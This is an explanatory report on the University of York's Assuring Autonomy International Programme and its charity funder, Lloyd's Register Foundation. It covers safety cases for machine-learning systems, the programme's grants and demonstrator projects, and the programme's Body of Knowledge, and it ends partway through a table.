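# Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York's Assuring Autonomy Programme

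## What safety assurance is, and who the charity and the university are

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (the Programme) was a research and training programme at the University of York, in the north of England, that ran from 2018 to 2023. Its researchers studied how to show that autonomous systems are safe enough to use. These systems are machines that sense, decide and act with little or no human control, such as driverless cars, crewless ships and some hospital equipment. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a UK charity that owns a ship-inspection business, paid most of the original £12 million. In January 2024 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, also at York, took over the work. Defence ministries also fund research on this problem, so the Programme is a useful case for examining what charity funding can do that defence funding might not.

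When the University of York (2017) announced the Programme, it justified it by saying that many industries already understood safety and its regulation well, but some of the organisations building the most advanced robots did not know established safety engineering practice.

### Safety assurance and the safety case

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It overlaps with making the system safe, but a company might build a safe machine and still have no way to convince a regulator or a hospital that it is safe.

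Engineers usually set out their reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the method was first formally used in the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, health services and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. It belongs to a style of regulation that sets a goal, lets the manufacturer choose how to reach it, and requires the manufacturer to argue that it has done so. This approach suits a new technology, for which nobody has yet written good detailed rules.

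A safety case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and an argument joining them. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through an example. The Programme funded the research, and the team came from York and the German car-parts maker Bosch.

Their claim was that a self-driving car will stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This claim is about the whole car and would apply whatever software it ran. To support it, the team had to work out what each part of the car must do. They focused on the software that detects pedestrians in images from a camera near the rear-view mirror. They estimated that a car travelling at 60 km/h on a damp road needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably. The detector must therefore find anyone on the crossing, or within a metre of it, while the car is still 50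 metres away. It must locate each person to within 50 centimetres and miss them in no more than one frame in five. It must meet these requirements in all the conditions where the car is allowed to drive itself, which engineers call the operational design domain. In the example, these conditions were UK roads in daylight and changeable weather.

These steps are written down largely so that anyone can check them. The team assumed braking that cuts a car's speed by 20 km/h every second. At that rate, a car stops from 60 km/h in about 25 metres, half the distance they allowed. A reviewer can find the extra distance from the written steps, though it does no harm because it only makes the detector's task stricter.

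The detector learns from example images, so the team began gathering evidence by comparing its training data with what the argument needed. They used JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe.

| What the argument needs | What the team found in the data |
|---|---|
| Crossings of the types on UK roads | No UK footage, and no pelican crossings (the British type with a button for pedestrians) |
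| The range of people who use them | Children and a man with a buggy, but no disabled people, little ethnic variety and no umbrellas |
| The permitted driving conditions | Some rain and snow, but no fog and no variation in the position of the sun |
| Pedestrians 50 metres away or more | Most pedestrians very close to the car |
| A correct label on every pedestrian | No information on how anyone had checked the labels |

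Tests of the trained detector went no better. It missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall in the image, averaged over different tolerances for false alarms. Among fully visible people, it missed 8% of those between 100 and 200 pixels tall, but 47% of those between 50 and 75. Smaller figures are generally farther away, so the detector did worst at the distances where the claim depends most on its performance.

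The claim fails on this evidence. Gauerhof and colleagues had expected a public data set to fall short, and they treated the gaps as a list of work to do, starting with filming at British crossings. Their detector was experimental, and its miss rates don't indicate how well commercial cars perform. The exercise is more useful as a demonstration of method. A single accuracy score would have shown that the detector was poor, but not that the data contained no pelican crossings.

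For a real system the argument can run to hundreds of steps, and engineers often draw it as a diagram. The most common format is Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at York developed. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its parts. A "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" is a way of splitting it into smaller claims, and a "solution" is evidence that supports one of them. Other boxes record the context and assumptions on which the argument depends.

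A safety case can be flawed. Its conclusion is the best that the available evidence supports, and new evidence can overturn it. Sir Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, found serious weaknesses in that aircraft's safety case. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases written only to confirm a decision already taken. To prevent this, Feakins and colleagues favour starting the safety case at the beginning of design and keeping it up to date until the system is retired. They therefore criticise much recent work on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because they think developers mostly argue after the fact that tests found no dangerous behaviour. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights succeeded. All three work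 at York, so they are defending their own field's method, but the pedestrian example supports their view, since most of its faults were in the data, long before anyone tested the detector.

### Why machine learning is hard to assure

For conventional software, engineers write a specification of what the program must do, programmers write code to meet it, and testers check the code against it. With machine learning, developers collect examples, such as images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the marks.

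Paterson and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. Suppose an unknown function *f* gives the right answer *y* for every input *x*. The developers have a finite set of pairs (*x*, *y*), which the algorithm uses to learn a second function, *h*, that approximates *f*. It does so by reducing the "loss", a measure of how far *h*'s answers are from the right ones. Safety depends on how *h* behaves on inputs that nobody collected. One frame of high-definition video consists of more than six million numbers, so nobody can try every possible image, or even list the kinds that matter.

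The data set therefore replaces much of the specification, but it is a poor substitute. Anything missing from the data, such as people under umbrellas, is in effect missing from the specification, even though no engineer decided that the car need not recognise them.

Older ways of checking code also work less well for neural networks, the kind of model in the pedestrian detector. Testers of safety-critical software traditionally measure whether their tests have exercised each condition in each decision the program makes. A neural network has no such list of written decisions. Its behaviour comes from many numerical weights, and a reader cannot tell what a weight is for by looking at it. Gauerhof and colleagues noted in 2020 that the traditional measure does not apply to neural networks, and that ISO 26262, the main international safety standard for car electronics, did not consider machine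 learning. Standards bodies have since begun to address AI, and ISO PAS 8800 now covers its use in road vehicles. Simon Burton, now a professor at the Centre, led the development of ISO PAS 8800, according to the University of York's *Our team*.

A second difficulty is that systems can change after approval. Safety cases have traditionally assumed that engineers can assess the risks once, before a system goes into use. *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, an account by members of the University of York's safety group of the group's influence, calls that assumption questionable at the best of times and clearly invalid for systems that adapt in operation. If a system goes on learning, or its makers retrain it and release a new version, it is no longer quite the same system that the regulator approved.

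A model that never changes can also fail because its surroundings change, for instance when a camera lens gets scratched. In the pedestrian example, one requirement was that the training data show the effects of such wear, but the public data set had no such images.

One response is to keep collecting evidence while the system is in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats logs, monitoring and drift reports (records of how far conditions or behaviour have moved from what developers saw in testing) as a separate category of evidence. In 2017, before the Programme began, York researchers proposed something similar, a "dynamic" assurance case that engineers update as the system adapts. With either approach, regulators still have to decide how much change the original approval should cover.

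### Lloyd's Register Foundation

Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that funded work on these problems, was set up in 2012, though the Lloyd's Register name dates from 1760. The Charity Commission's *Governing document Lloyd's Register Foundation* lists two legal purposes. One is to secure high technical standards in design, construction and operation, to protect life and property at sea, on land and in the air. The other is to educate the public in transport, engineering and technology. Neither purpose is limited to ships, so the Foundation can also fund research on driverless cars or hospital equipment.

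Lloyd's Register Foundation owns all the shares in Lloyd's Register Group Limited, whose main business is ship classification. The company publishes technical rules for building and maintaining ships, and its surveyors check that ships meet them. Shipowners pay for this largely because insurers and governments want to see a certificate. According to the Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025), the company inspects more than 9,000 ships a year and also sells advice, training and fleet software. The company has about 4,250 employees, and the Foundation has 50. The Foundation pays for research on assurance while owning a firm that sells assurance, which is at least a potential conflict of interest.

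Headline figures for the Foundation's income are misleading. In Civil Society's *£951m Lloyd's Register Foundation is largest registered charity* (2014), a charity-sector news outlet ranked it first among charities filing accounts with the regulator. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Lloyd's Register Foundation* gives £691.74 million for the year to June 2025. Almost all of that is what customers paid the company. Only the profit that the company hands over reaches the charity, as the regulator itself points out in the Charity Commission's *Lloyd's Register Foundation*, its main register entry. The Foundation's own accounts give a much smaller picture:

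| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations from the company | £20.0m | £5.0m |
| Income from investments | £9.6m | £8.0m |
| Total income | £29.6m | £13.0m |
| Grants | £18.1m | £17.6m |
| Total spending | £26.8m | £26.1m |

The company's donation fell by three quarters in a year, but the Foundation could keep its grants almost level because it has an endowment. The company gave the Foundation £206.4 million of assets in September 2012, and the endowment was worth £320.1 million in June 2025. The trustees aim to preserve the real value of the original gift, but they may spend from it when income falls short.

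The Foundation has had to hold back £100 million of the endowment because it must pay up to that amount into the company's pension scheme if the company becomes insolvent. The charity can make promises that last for years and get through a poor year, but it is not financially independent of the business it owns.

The Foundation chooses most of what it funds itself, after consulting its community and looking at the evidence on where the problems are, according to its *Calls for funding*. Applicants either receive an invitation or answer a public call. Under the rules in the 2025 accounts, the chief executive approves every grant, a committee must also approve those above £1 million, and the board of trustees must also approve those above £2 million. Recipients then report in stages against agreed objectives. If similar rules applied in 2017, the York grant would have needed the full board's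 approval.

The Programme was a big commitment for a funder the size of Lloyd's Register Foundation. In 2017/18, the year the Programme started, the Foundation made 35 new awards worth £23.9 million in total, and its active grants came to £120 million.

### Safety engineering at York before 2018

York was an established centre for this work well before it received the charity's money. John McDermid, who leads its High Integrity Systems Engineering group, became professor of software engineering there in 1987, and by 2017 the university could claim thirty years of research and training in the field. The group has taught a master's degree in safety-critical systems engineering since 1995, and between 2013 and 2020 it gave short courses to 666 people from 111 organisations. Its members developed the notation for safety cases and helped to write the standards, and Tim Kelly drafted the safety-case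 guidance in ISO 26262. These details come from the University of York's submission to the UK's national assessment of research, in which a university has reason to present itself well, though letters from Bosch and others support it. The group had long worked for defence as well as civil industry, and McDermid had advised Rolls-Royce, the Ministry of Defence and NASA, according to the University of York's *Professor John McDermid*. In the early 2000s he was working on the safety of neural networks for controlling Rolls-Royce engines and of adaptive flight control for NASA. He had therefore worked on software that learns for well over a decade when he became the Programme's director in January 2018.

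## The 2016 review and the £12 million grant

The Programme that McDermid took charge of grew out of a report the Foundation had published fifteen months earlier, the *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016). The Foundation commissions foresight reviews to learn how a new technology might affect safety and where its own money could help. Five robotics specialists, all working in Britain but none at York, wrote this one, led by David Lane of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh.

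Lane's co-authors came from the University of Sheffield, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and two private companies. They planned the review in January 2016 and held a two-day workshop in London that March. Fourteen outside experts took part, including an ethicist, a sociologist, a lawyer, a manager from Dyson and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Three of the Foundation's staff and six people from the company it owns also attended. The team also ran an open online survey, to which 36 people contributed. The team wanted replies from users, scientists, economists, investors and regulators, according to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Invitation to contribute to the Lloyd's Register Foundation RAS Foresight Review Survey*.

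The Foundation had asked the team to look for "white spaces" where its support could make a difference, so the review was unlikely to conclude that the Foundation should do nothing. Large grants had also followed several earlier reviews. The notice that launched the *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* lists £10 million for the Alan Turing Institute after a review of big data, £9 million for nanotechnology research, and £10 million for a resilience engineering programme with the engineering firm Arup. Spending £10 million on robot safety was therefore a normal next step for the Foundation.

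### What the review found

Much of the review is about using robots to make other things safer. In the 1970s, for example, divers maintained the North Sea's oil platforms, which exposed them to long periods under pressure. By the 1990s remotely operated vehicles had largely replaced them, which helped reduce deaths and injuries. Lane and his co-authors expected similar gains from robots that inspect industrial plant. Before a person can enter a pressure vessel, workers must disconnect and vent it until the vapour falls to a safe level. A robot could go in with fewer precautions and inspect the vessel more thoroughly.

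The robot needs assurance too, because its inspection can't support a claim that the vessel is sound unless someone can show that the robot reliably finds cracks.

This is hard to show partly because of where the machines work. A welding robot on a production line works behind barriers, and engineers can test that arrangement, but a machine that works among the public will meet conditions that nobody can list in advance. Engineers may also be unable to safely reproduce in tests some conditions they know are critical, such as people stepping in front of a car.

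Machines that keep learning after approval add to the difficulty. One way round this is to let the machine learn during development, then switch the learning off before testing and leave it off. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation review, Lane and his co-authors objected that this gives up some of the benefit of learning. It also doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen situations. In the review's timeline, assurance processes for learning systems emerge between 2021 and 2026.

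Lane and his co-authors were most forceful about handover, when a machine gives control back to a person. They called it a "myth" that even skilled operators can suddenly take control safely, though designers often treat the human as the backup. Their examples of people making bad decisions when flooded with information include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic. They concluded that it may be safer to let the machine go on deciding, even if it sometimes fails, and that designers should put more effort into how it fails. Assurance is harder if the human is not a reliable backup, because the safety case then has to depend on the machine.

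Some of the obstacles were commercial. Standards for safety-critical software already existed in 2016, but meeting the strictest levels could make a robot too expensive to be worth buying. Owners of industrial plant also tend to keep their data on cracks and failures to themselves, although shared data would help everyone predict failures.

The authors were cautious about regulation. They thought rules for particular uses, such as medicine or shipping, would work better than rules for the technology itself, because the latter would soon be out of date. They preferred to extend existing law on products, contracts and liability when a need arose, because they feared too much early regulation would restrict the market.

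They recommended work in nine areas. When the Foundation put out a public call on the subject a few months later, it made four of these its main focus and listed the rest as other interests.

| Area | What the review proposed | Place in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance of learning systems | A detailed investigation of how to certify machines that learn | Main |
| Self-certification | A small trial in which plant or structures check their own condition while in use | Main |
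| Software integrity | Cheaper ways to meet software safety standards | Main |
| Shared curation of knowledge | A common platform from which robots can fetch maintenance data and procedures | Main |
| Open data standards | A body to develop common standards for robot data across industries | Other |
| Open data sets | Shared records of real failures, with an "honest broker" to hold them | Other |
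| Cybersecurity | Scoping work with security researchers, and perhaps a public hacking challenge | Other |
| Ethics and public trust | Internationally agreed ethical standards for robots | Other |
| Skills | Support for teachers and students, and secondments into the assurance industry | Other |

Lane and his co-authors concentrated on assurance because they thought research programmes around the world already dealt with much of the sensing, control and planning that robots need, which left assurance as the "white space". The European Union was investing €700 million, and the UK government had put in more than £200 million. The American programmes they listed included two military ones, run by the research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. They did not work out how much any of these funders spent on safety, so the review is weak evidence that defence funders neglected it. They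 had no objection to working with defence either, and their list of possible test sites begins with naval ships.

### How York got the grant

The call closed on 28 February 2017. Lloyd's Register Foundation asked companies and research organisations for expressions of interest, and was not yet inviting bids for a defined programme. It wanted to find out who was active in the field and might join a network or programme, and what projects already existed, so that it could build on them and avoid duplicating them. In March it held workshops to develop the priorities. By the end of June it had awarded York £10 million, according to the foundation's *It all adds up* (2017).

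The Foundation's open call was a search for possible partners, and it is unclear whether York replied to it or the Foundation approached York. The Foundation described its awards that year as split about equally by value between "directive" grants, where it led the process, and "responsive" grants, where the applicant made an unsolicited approach. York's £10 million and another £10 million, for a consortium with the Health and Safety Executive and the University of Manchester, made up most of the £22.8 million awarded, so one must have counted as directive and the other as responsive. York's grant looks directive because it followed the Foundation's own review and call, but the Foundation did not say which was which.

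The Foundation had only 17 employees at the time, and its chief executive, Richard Clegg, described staffing as a key challenge. That may help explain why it gave a large sum to one university, which could then pass some of it on, rather than managing dozens of small robotics grants itself from London.

York followed the review's recommendations only in part. It took up the assurance of learning systems, which suited its experience, but its early list of problems to solve does not include self-certification. Lane and his co-authors wanted a shared knowledge service that robots could consult for maintenance data, whereas York's Body of Knowledge is guidance for engineers and regulators. York also worked on assuring robots themselves, which the review had treated largely as a means of inspecting other things.

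This change is somewhat relevant to the Foundation's potential conflict of interest. Equipment that certified itself could reduce the need for surveyors, whom the Foundation's company employs, and the review described the idea as disruptive for the assurance industry. The Foundation still made it one of the call's four main interests, which suggests that it was not simply protecting the company. York may have left the idea off its list simply because its researchers were better at other things.

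### The terms of the grant

The contract ran for five years from January 2018. The Foundation provided £10 million, and York added about £2 million for management and leadership. In *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, a talk from around autumn 2018, Kelly said the plan was for other organisations to do significant parts of the work, because York had neither the money nor the expertise to solve the problem alone. He also argued that many of the problems were global. A crewless ship, for instance, cannot have a separate safety solution for each country it visits.

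The work had four strands:

- helping project teams to assure real machines and prototypes, and to deal with their regulation
- more basic research, for example on the assurance of deep learning
- education and training for people who work in robotics, AI and safety
- support for an international community of researchers, companies and regulators.

Every strand was to contribute to the Body of Knowledge or make use of it.

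To answer Kelly's questions, the basic research would have to depart far from older practice. Safety engineers have traditionally asked what happens when a part fails. But a self-driving car can hit someone while every part works as intended, so engineers also have to assure its normal functions. Kelly also asked whether a machine that learns in use needs a dynamic safety case, of the kind York researchers had proposed in 2017. He asked what level of risk people should accept, a question engineers can't answer on their own.

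Kelly lists 18 people on the team. The Programme also had a Governing Council, which included a member from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. This was a sensible choice for a programme that wanted to influence regulation and industry, because the Board neither sells vehicles nor writes the rules for them, and its investigators see how safety arrangements fail in practice. The Programme's early list of unsolved problems also included the investigation of incidents and accidents.

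On the original terms, the money would have run out at the end of 2022. But the University of York's announcement had described the five years as "initial", and the Programme lasted for six. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme publish 'A Year in Review'* called 2022 the "penultimate year", so the two organisations had settled on a sixth by about the time the fifth ended.

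The extra year does not seem to have brought extra money. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* gives £12 million for 2018 to 2023, the same sum York had announced for five years. Neither York nor the Foundation gives a reason for the extension in these accounts. The pandemic is a plausible cause, since some of the projects needed access to hospitals and factories, and funders often let a project spread its grant over a longer period when work falls behind.

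### The demonstrator calls

The Programme funded other organisations mainly through demonstrator projects, in which teams tested ways of assuring a real machine or prototype. The 2016 review had recommended something similar called "living laboratories", realistic sites where developers could try out prototypes over long periods.

The Programme chose its first five projects in 2018, at a cost of £2.2 million. McDermid announced another call at the official launch on 5 July that year (University of York, *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme*, 2018). The call offered up to ten awards of £100,000 to £500,000 each, so ten at the maximum would have used half of the Foundation's grant. Applicants had about nine weeks to respond.

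The University of York's *Up to £500,000 awards available for demonstrator projects* (2018) sets out the conditions for the awards. Companies, universities and mixed groups could apply from anywhere in the world. Each team had to address a "critical barrier", the Programme's term for an unsolved problem that keeps a safe system out of use or allows an unsafe one into use. Teams had to build on existing work and produce something they could use in trials, which ruled out designing a robot from scratch. They also had to suggest ways of assuring or regulating the technology, involve regulators, and produce results relevant to other industries and technologies, so a company that only wanted help to certify its own product would have struggled to qualify.

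In the same announcement, McDermid said the Foundation had found assurance and regulation to be the biggest obstacle to gaining the benefits of autonomous systems. This claim is stronger than the review's recommendations, which do not rank the nine areas, but it fairly reflects their emphasis. Lane and his co-authors noted that most of the recommendations concerned assurance.

A year later, the University of York announced five more projects in *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence* (2019). One went to the University of Oxford, one to the Australian National University, one to the University of Virginia with Carnegie Mellon University and York, and one to the University of Sheffield with York. The fifth, a feasibility study, went to the University of Hertfordshire.

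| | Projects | Total | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2018 | 5 | £2.2 million | £440,000 |
| Announced July 2019 | 5 | more than £1.2 million | about £240,000 |
| All projects, 2018 to 2023 | 26 | more than £5.5 million | about £210,000 |

The sums for the first two rounds add up to £3.4 million, or 34% of the Foundation's £10 million. But York announced in 2019 that the total so far was "almost £3 million", which is about 30%. Some of the first contracts may have come to less than York had set aside, as it was still finalising them in autumn 2018. On either figure, the Programme had committed roughly a third of the charity's money to projects by July 2019, when 30% of the original five years had passed. That share doesn't include York's spending on its own researchers and on training.

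The Programme seems to have given its early projects larger awards than its later ones. If it had funded only the ten projects in the table by mid-2019, the other 16 shared between £2.1 million and £2.5 million, an average of roughly £130,000 to £160,000. The figure for all 26 projects comes from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*.

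These figures also allow a rough check of the promise that other organisations would do significant parts of the work. If all £5.5 million came from the Foundation's grant, just over half of the grant went to the projects. However, the Foundation calls the sum "investment" without saying who paid, so it could include money from partners. York's researchers were also partners in two of the five projects announced in 2019, one on factory robots that work beside people and the other on handing control of a car back to the driver. There were good reasons to include York's safety specialists, but it meant the university was both running the calls and working on some of the winning projects. Other organisations therefore probably received less than the total suggests.

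### How the terms shaped the work

The Programme covered several sectors because each project had to produce results that other industries could use. Kelly listed the first five projects as care robots, construction machinery, factory robots, a hospital's medication system and self-driving vehicles. Their leaders or sites were in Bristol, Sweden, Italy, Derby and Japan respectively. Adelard, a safety consultancy, led the vehicle work in Japan. York was also discussing the safety of a driverless combine harvester and tractor with Harper Adams, an agricultural university, and hoped to turn this into a full project.

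Health care eventually became the largest group of projects. The University of York's *AAIP Demonstrators* lists eleven projects under health and social care and four under cars. This balance is striking for a charity funded by ship inspection, though its legal purposes allow it.

With 26 small projects spread across many industries, the programme could not study any one industry in great depth. Teams working on a hospital drug pump and a quarry truck may also have little to learn from each other. The University of York's *Demonstrators* describes the lessons as "often transferable to other sectors". The conditions of the call gave teams a reason to aim for transferable lessons, but a team can write up its results in general terms without anyone in another industry using them.

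The terms also favoured public results. York announced in 2019 that the findings of the new projects would go into the Body of Knowledge, which was free to read. In *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely*, Lloyd's Register Foundation likewise described the outputs of all the Programme's work as feeding into it. On its page about the demonstrators, York says only that "much of this research" is there. That would let a company keep some details of its product private while the general method became public.

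Every strand of the work was tied to one free resource, the Body of Knowledge, so outside teams with very different machines had a common place to record what they learned. Much of the grant's value therefore depended on whether engineers and regulators would find this resource useful, and in 2018 York had barely begun to write it.

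## The Body of Knowledge, 2018 to 2023

McDermid set out his plan for the Body of Knowledge in June 2018. He wanted a "trustworthy wiki", a free website that many people could contribute to and the York team would curate. He hoped developers, regulators, insurers, lawyers and the public would use it.

Serving all these readers is hard because a developer wants to know how to test a camera, an insurer what a crash is likely to cost, and a lawyer who is liable for it. Making a wiki trustworthy is also hard. Wikipedia grew quickly because almost anyone can edit it, but an engineer who relies on guidance in a safety case has to be able to say who wrote it and why a regulator should believe it. Curators can check this, but then every contribution has to wait for their review.

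McDermid divided the guidance into problems, principles and practices, and used a care robot as his example. For a robot that helps a frail person out of a chair, the problem could be that any machine strong enough to lift people is strong enough to injure them. One principle might be to limit the robot's force to what the person's body can bear, even if the motors can deliver more. The practices would be specific steps, such as putting a cut-off in a part of the software that doesn't learn, then testing it on a dummy. A factory could apply the same principle to a robot arm, with quite different measurements, so the division suited a programme meant to share lessons between industries.

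Contributors from so many fields also needed a common vocabulary. In the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, assurance is "justified confidence in a property", and an accident is an unintended event, or sequence of events, that leads to harm, so an event can count as an accident even if nothing breaks. Authors could define a word such as "hazard" differently in guidance for one industry, but the standard meaning applied everywhere else.

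### Sense, understand, decide, act

The York team described an autonomous system as running in a loop of four steps. The machine senses its surroundings, identifies what is there, decides what to do and acts. Its action changes the surroundings, and the loop begins again. A care robot's camera might detect a shape on the floor, and the robot would then recognise that a person has fallen, decide to call for help and place the call.

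Kelly used the loop in his 2018 talk to show where AI enters such a machine. In York and Bosch's pedestrian example, machine learning does the understanding, and other software can then decide whether to brake.

The loop helps engineers write requirements and trace faults. A robot with an excellent camera may still mistake a person who has fallen for one who is resting, so the Body of Knowledge has separate headings for sensing requirements and understanding requirements, and for checking that a system meets each. This separation works best for machines with separate components for each step. Some driving systems now use a single neural network to get from camera images to steering and braking, which makes it much harder to write or check a separate requirement for understanding.

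### The fourteen critical barriers

In July 2018 the Programme listed 14 critical barriers, the unsolved problems that its projects were supposed to work on. The list was still online in July 2026, as the University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)*.

| Barrier | Unsolved question |
|---|---|
| Adaptation | How can anyone show that a machine is still safe after it has changed its own behaviour? |
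| Bounding behaviour | How can engineers find the limits of safe operation, such as poor visibility, and make the machine safe before it reaches them? |
| Cross-domain usage | If a robot's skill works in a factory, how can a hospital tell whether it is good enough there? |
| Explanations | Which of a machine's many decisions need explaining to users or regulators, and how? |
| Handover | How can a person taking back control know enough about the situation to do so safely? |
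| Human-robot interaction | How can a powerful robot avoid injuring the people it has to touch? |
| Incident and accident investigation | What data do investigators need, including from systems not directly involved? |
| Monitoring | How can people who supervise a machine keep paying attention? |
| Risk acceptance | How can regulators and the public decide whether to accept a risk that is hard to estimate? |
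| Role of simulation | When is simulation good enough evidence to allow controlled use? |
| Systems of systems | How can machines that are safe alone also be safe together? |
| Training and testing AI | How can developers show that their data covers enough of the real environment? |
| Validation | How can engineers check that a machine suits its real surroundings? |
| Verification | How can engineers check that a machine, and especially its AI, meets its requirements? |

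Some of these are questions for engineers, but risk acceptance is partly a matter of public values, and accident investigation depends on what the law requires companies to hand over. The barriers also overlap. A team that trains a pedestrian detector on simulated images faces the barriers on simulation, training data and verification.

Besides safe machines staying out of use and unsafe ones getting in, the University of York lists the dangers of slow adoption, adoption stalling in one industry, and a backlash after accidents. The university also assumes that, without an agreed way to assess a machine, some regulators will refuse it, while others will let it through because their rules give them no grounds for refusal. If that is right, better assessment methods would sometimes speed up approval and sometimes prevent it.

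York was more open to the possibility of safe handover to an operator than Lane and his co-authors had been in the 2016 review. York asked how engineers could make sure that an operator knows enough to take over.

### Structure and first guidance

York had the full structure ready by July 2019 and released the first practical guidance on 8 April 2020, more than two years into what was then a five-year contract. According to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020), the structure had 67 headings, each with a definition and a description, in four areas:

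1. defining what the system must do
2. building a system that does it
3. understanding and controlling the ways in which it might depart from that behaviour
4. gaining approval to operate it.

The headings follow roughly the order in which a developer would meet the problems. Most of the guidance was written after the headings, so a reader could find a clear description of a problem with no advice about it. The empty headings usefully showed possible contributors what York still needed.

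The first authors were the York team, people from the demonstrator projects, and Programme Fellows, who were visitors from industry, government, health care and universities. Anyone else had to email the team to contribute, which made the Body of Knowledge more like an edited handbook than a wiki. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme presented it as a complement to formal standards, so following it would not by itself satisfy a regulator.

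### TIGARS, from grant to entry

Adelard's road-vehicle project was one of the first five demonstrators, and its grant led to guidance. The project was called TIGARS, short for "Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS". Adelard worked with the company Witz, Kanagawa and Nagoya universities in Japan, and City, University of London. The UK Department for Transport also supported the work.

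The team wrote technical notes on eight subjects, including cybersecurity, standards and the mathematical checking of machine-learning software. Bloomfield and Khlaaf (2020) introduced the notes and offered them to anyone who acknowledged the source.

One note is about simulation, which is also on the list of critical barriers. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) explains why developers rely on it. The paper cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety through road driving alone, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Testing an unproven car among the public is also hard to justify. The closer a test is to real traffic, the harder it is to control and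 repeat, so developers tend to want several kinds of test.

The team ran two kinds of tests on a self-driving golf cart. The cart had a stereo camera, which judges distance by comparing two views, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It found and identified objects in images with YOLO, a widely used neural network. In one set of tests, the cart ran on rollers indoors, facing panels with pictures of people or cars. The other set was entirely virtual.

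The indoor tests found faults at several points in the loop:

- **Sensing:** the distance readings were inconsistent at close range. An object standing still at a safe distance sometimes seemed too close, and the cart braked for it.
- **Understanding:** YOLO often classified the panel with a car on it as a bed. The picture had a lot of white space around the car, and the team thought the network had learned from images with different backgrounds. It also took some nearby equipment for a fridge.
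- **Deciding:** after a single command to brake, the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely.

Together, the sensing and deciding faults could make the cart stop for no reason after one bad reading, and on a road the car behind might then hit it. The team proposed that the cart should brake only after several braking signals in a row. This would prevent some false stops but delay the response to a real obstacle, so engineers would have to work out how much delay would be safe.

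To stop the network from identifying the car as a bed, the team suggested printing a road behind the car or removing "bed" from the network's possible answers, since the network often also detected a car with lower confidence. Removing "bed" might get the cart through the test, but the network would still depend on the background in ways that nobody fully understood.

The virtual tests did not reveal the poor recognition of cars or the braking fault. They also did not reveal that the lidar sometimes failed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. The simulator ran slower than real time, covering only about 57 seconds of driving in a minute, and its timing varied from one run to the next. Bloomfield and colleagues list repeatability as a potential strength of virtual testing, but they could not repeat these tests exactly, so engineers who changed the software and reran a test could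 not be sure that the change had caused any difference in the result.

These results are better evidence about testing methods than about the cart. The laboratory was so small that the team had to scale down the cart's speeds and distances, and the camera had been more accurate at the distances it was designed for. The size of the room therefore caused some of the errors. The results still support the team's conclusion that developers should test in more than one way.

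*1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, the project's entry in the Body of Knowledge by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, reviews research on how people behave in and around self-driving cars. It includes none of the work described above. The grant paid for experiments, but the authors' knowledge of the field was more useful for this entry.

They report, for instance, that a driver needs 8 to 10 seconds to take back control comfortably. A car at 60 km/h covers 130 to 170 metres in that time. The pedestrian detector in the York and Bosch example had to find people from 50 metres away, so a driver who had stopped paying attention could not serve as its backup. Drivers can react faster in an emergency, but probably not reliably enough to justify relying on it in a safety case.

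They also explain why safety drivers, who sit in test cars ready to intervene, may become less effective as the car improves. Interventions become rare, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Developers also fix the faults that safety drivers notice, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones that drivers miss. A company that reports fewer interventions each month may have a safer car, or one whose remaining faults are harder to see.

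Bloomfield and colleagues also consider people outside the car. They cite a poll suggesting that human drivers will "bully" self-driving cars, which the drivers expect to be cautious and obey the rules. Another risk, which they say has had little attention, is that someone used to automatic features will rent a car without them and wait for it to brake by itself. A designer should consider all of these, and the references are a good start. But the entry has little on what evidence would show that a design had dealt with them, which is what an engineer writing a safety case needs most.

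### How much York published, and who read it

The Body of Knowledge contained 35 to 40 pieces of guidance, depending on the count. The site had about 5,600 unique page views in 2021, or roughly 15 a day. This measure counts each page a visitor opens, so there must have been fewer visits than views. Page views alone also don't show whether anyone used the guidance. A specialist resource can matter with few readers if they are regulators or people who write standards, and York tried to find out who its readers were with a form asking for their jobs and organisations.

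The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's index page, *Body of Knowledge*, gives the best view of what the resource covers. It has guidance under about 27 of the 67 headings.

| Area | Headings with guidance in the index | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Defining required behaviour | 6 | Hazards, operating environment, human/machine interactions |
| Implementing the system | 15 | Training data, simulation, monitoring in use |
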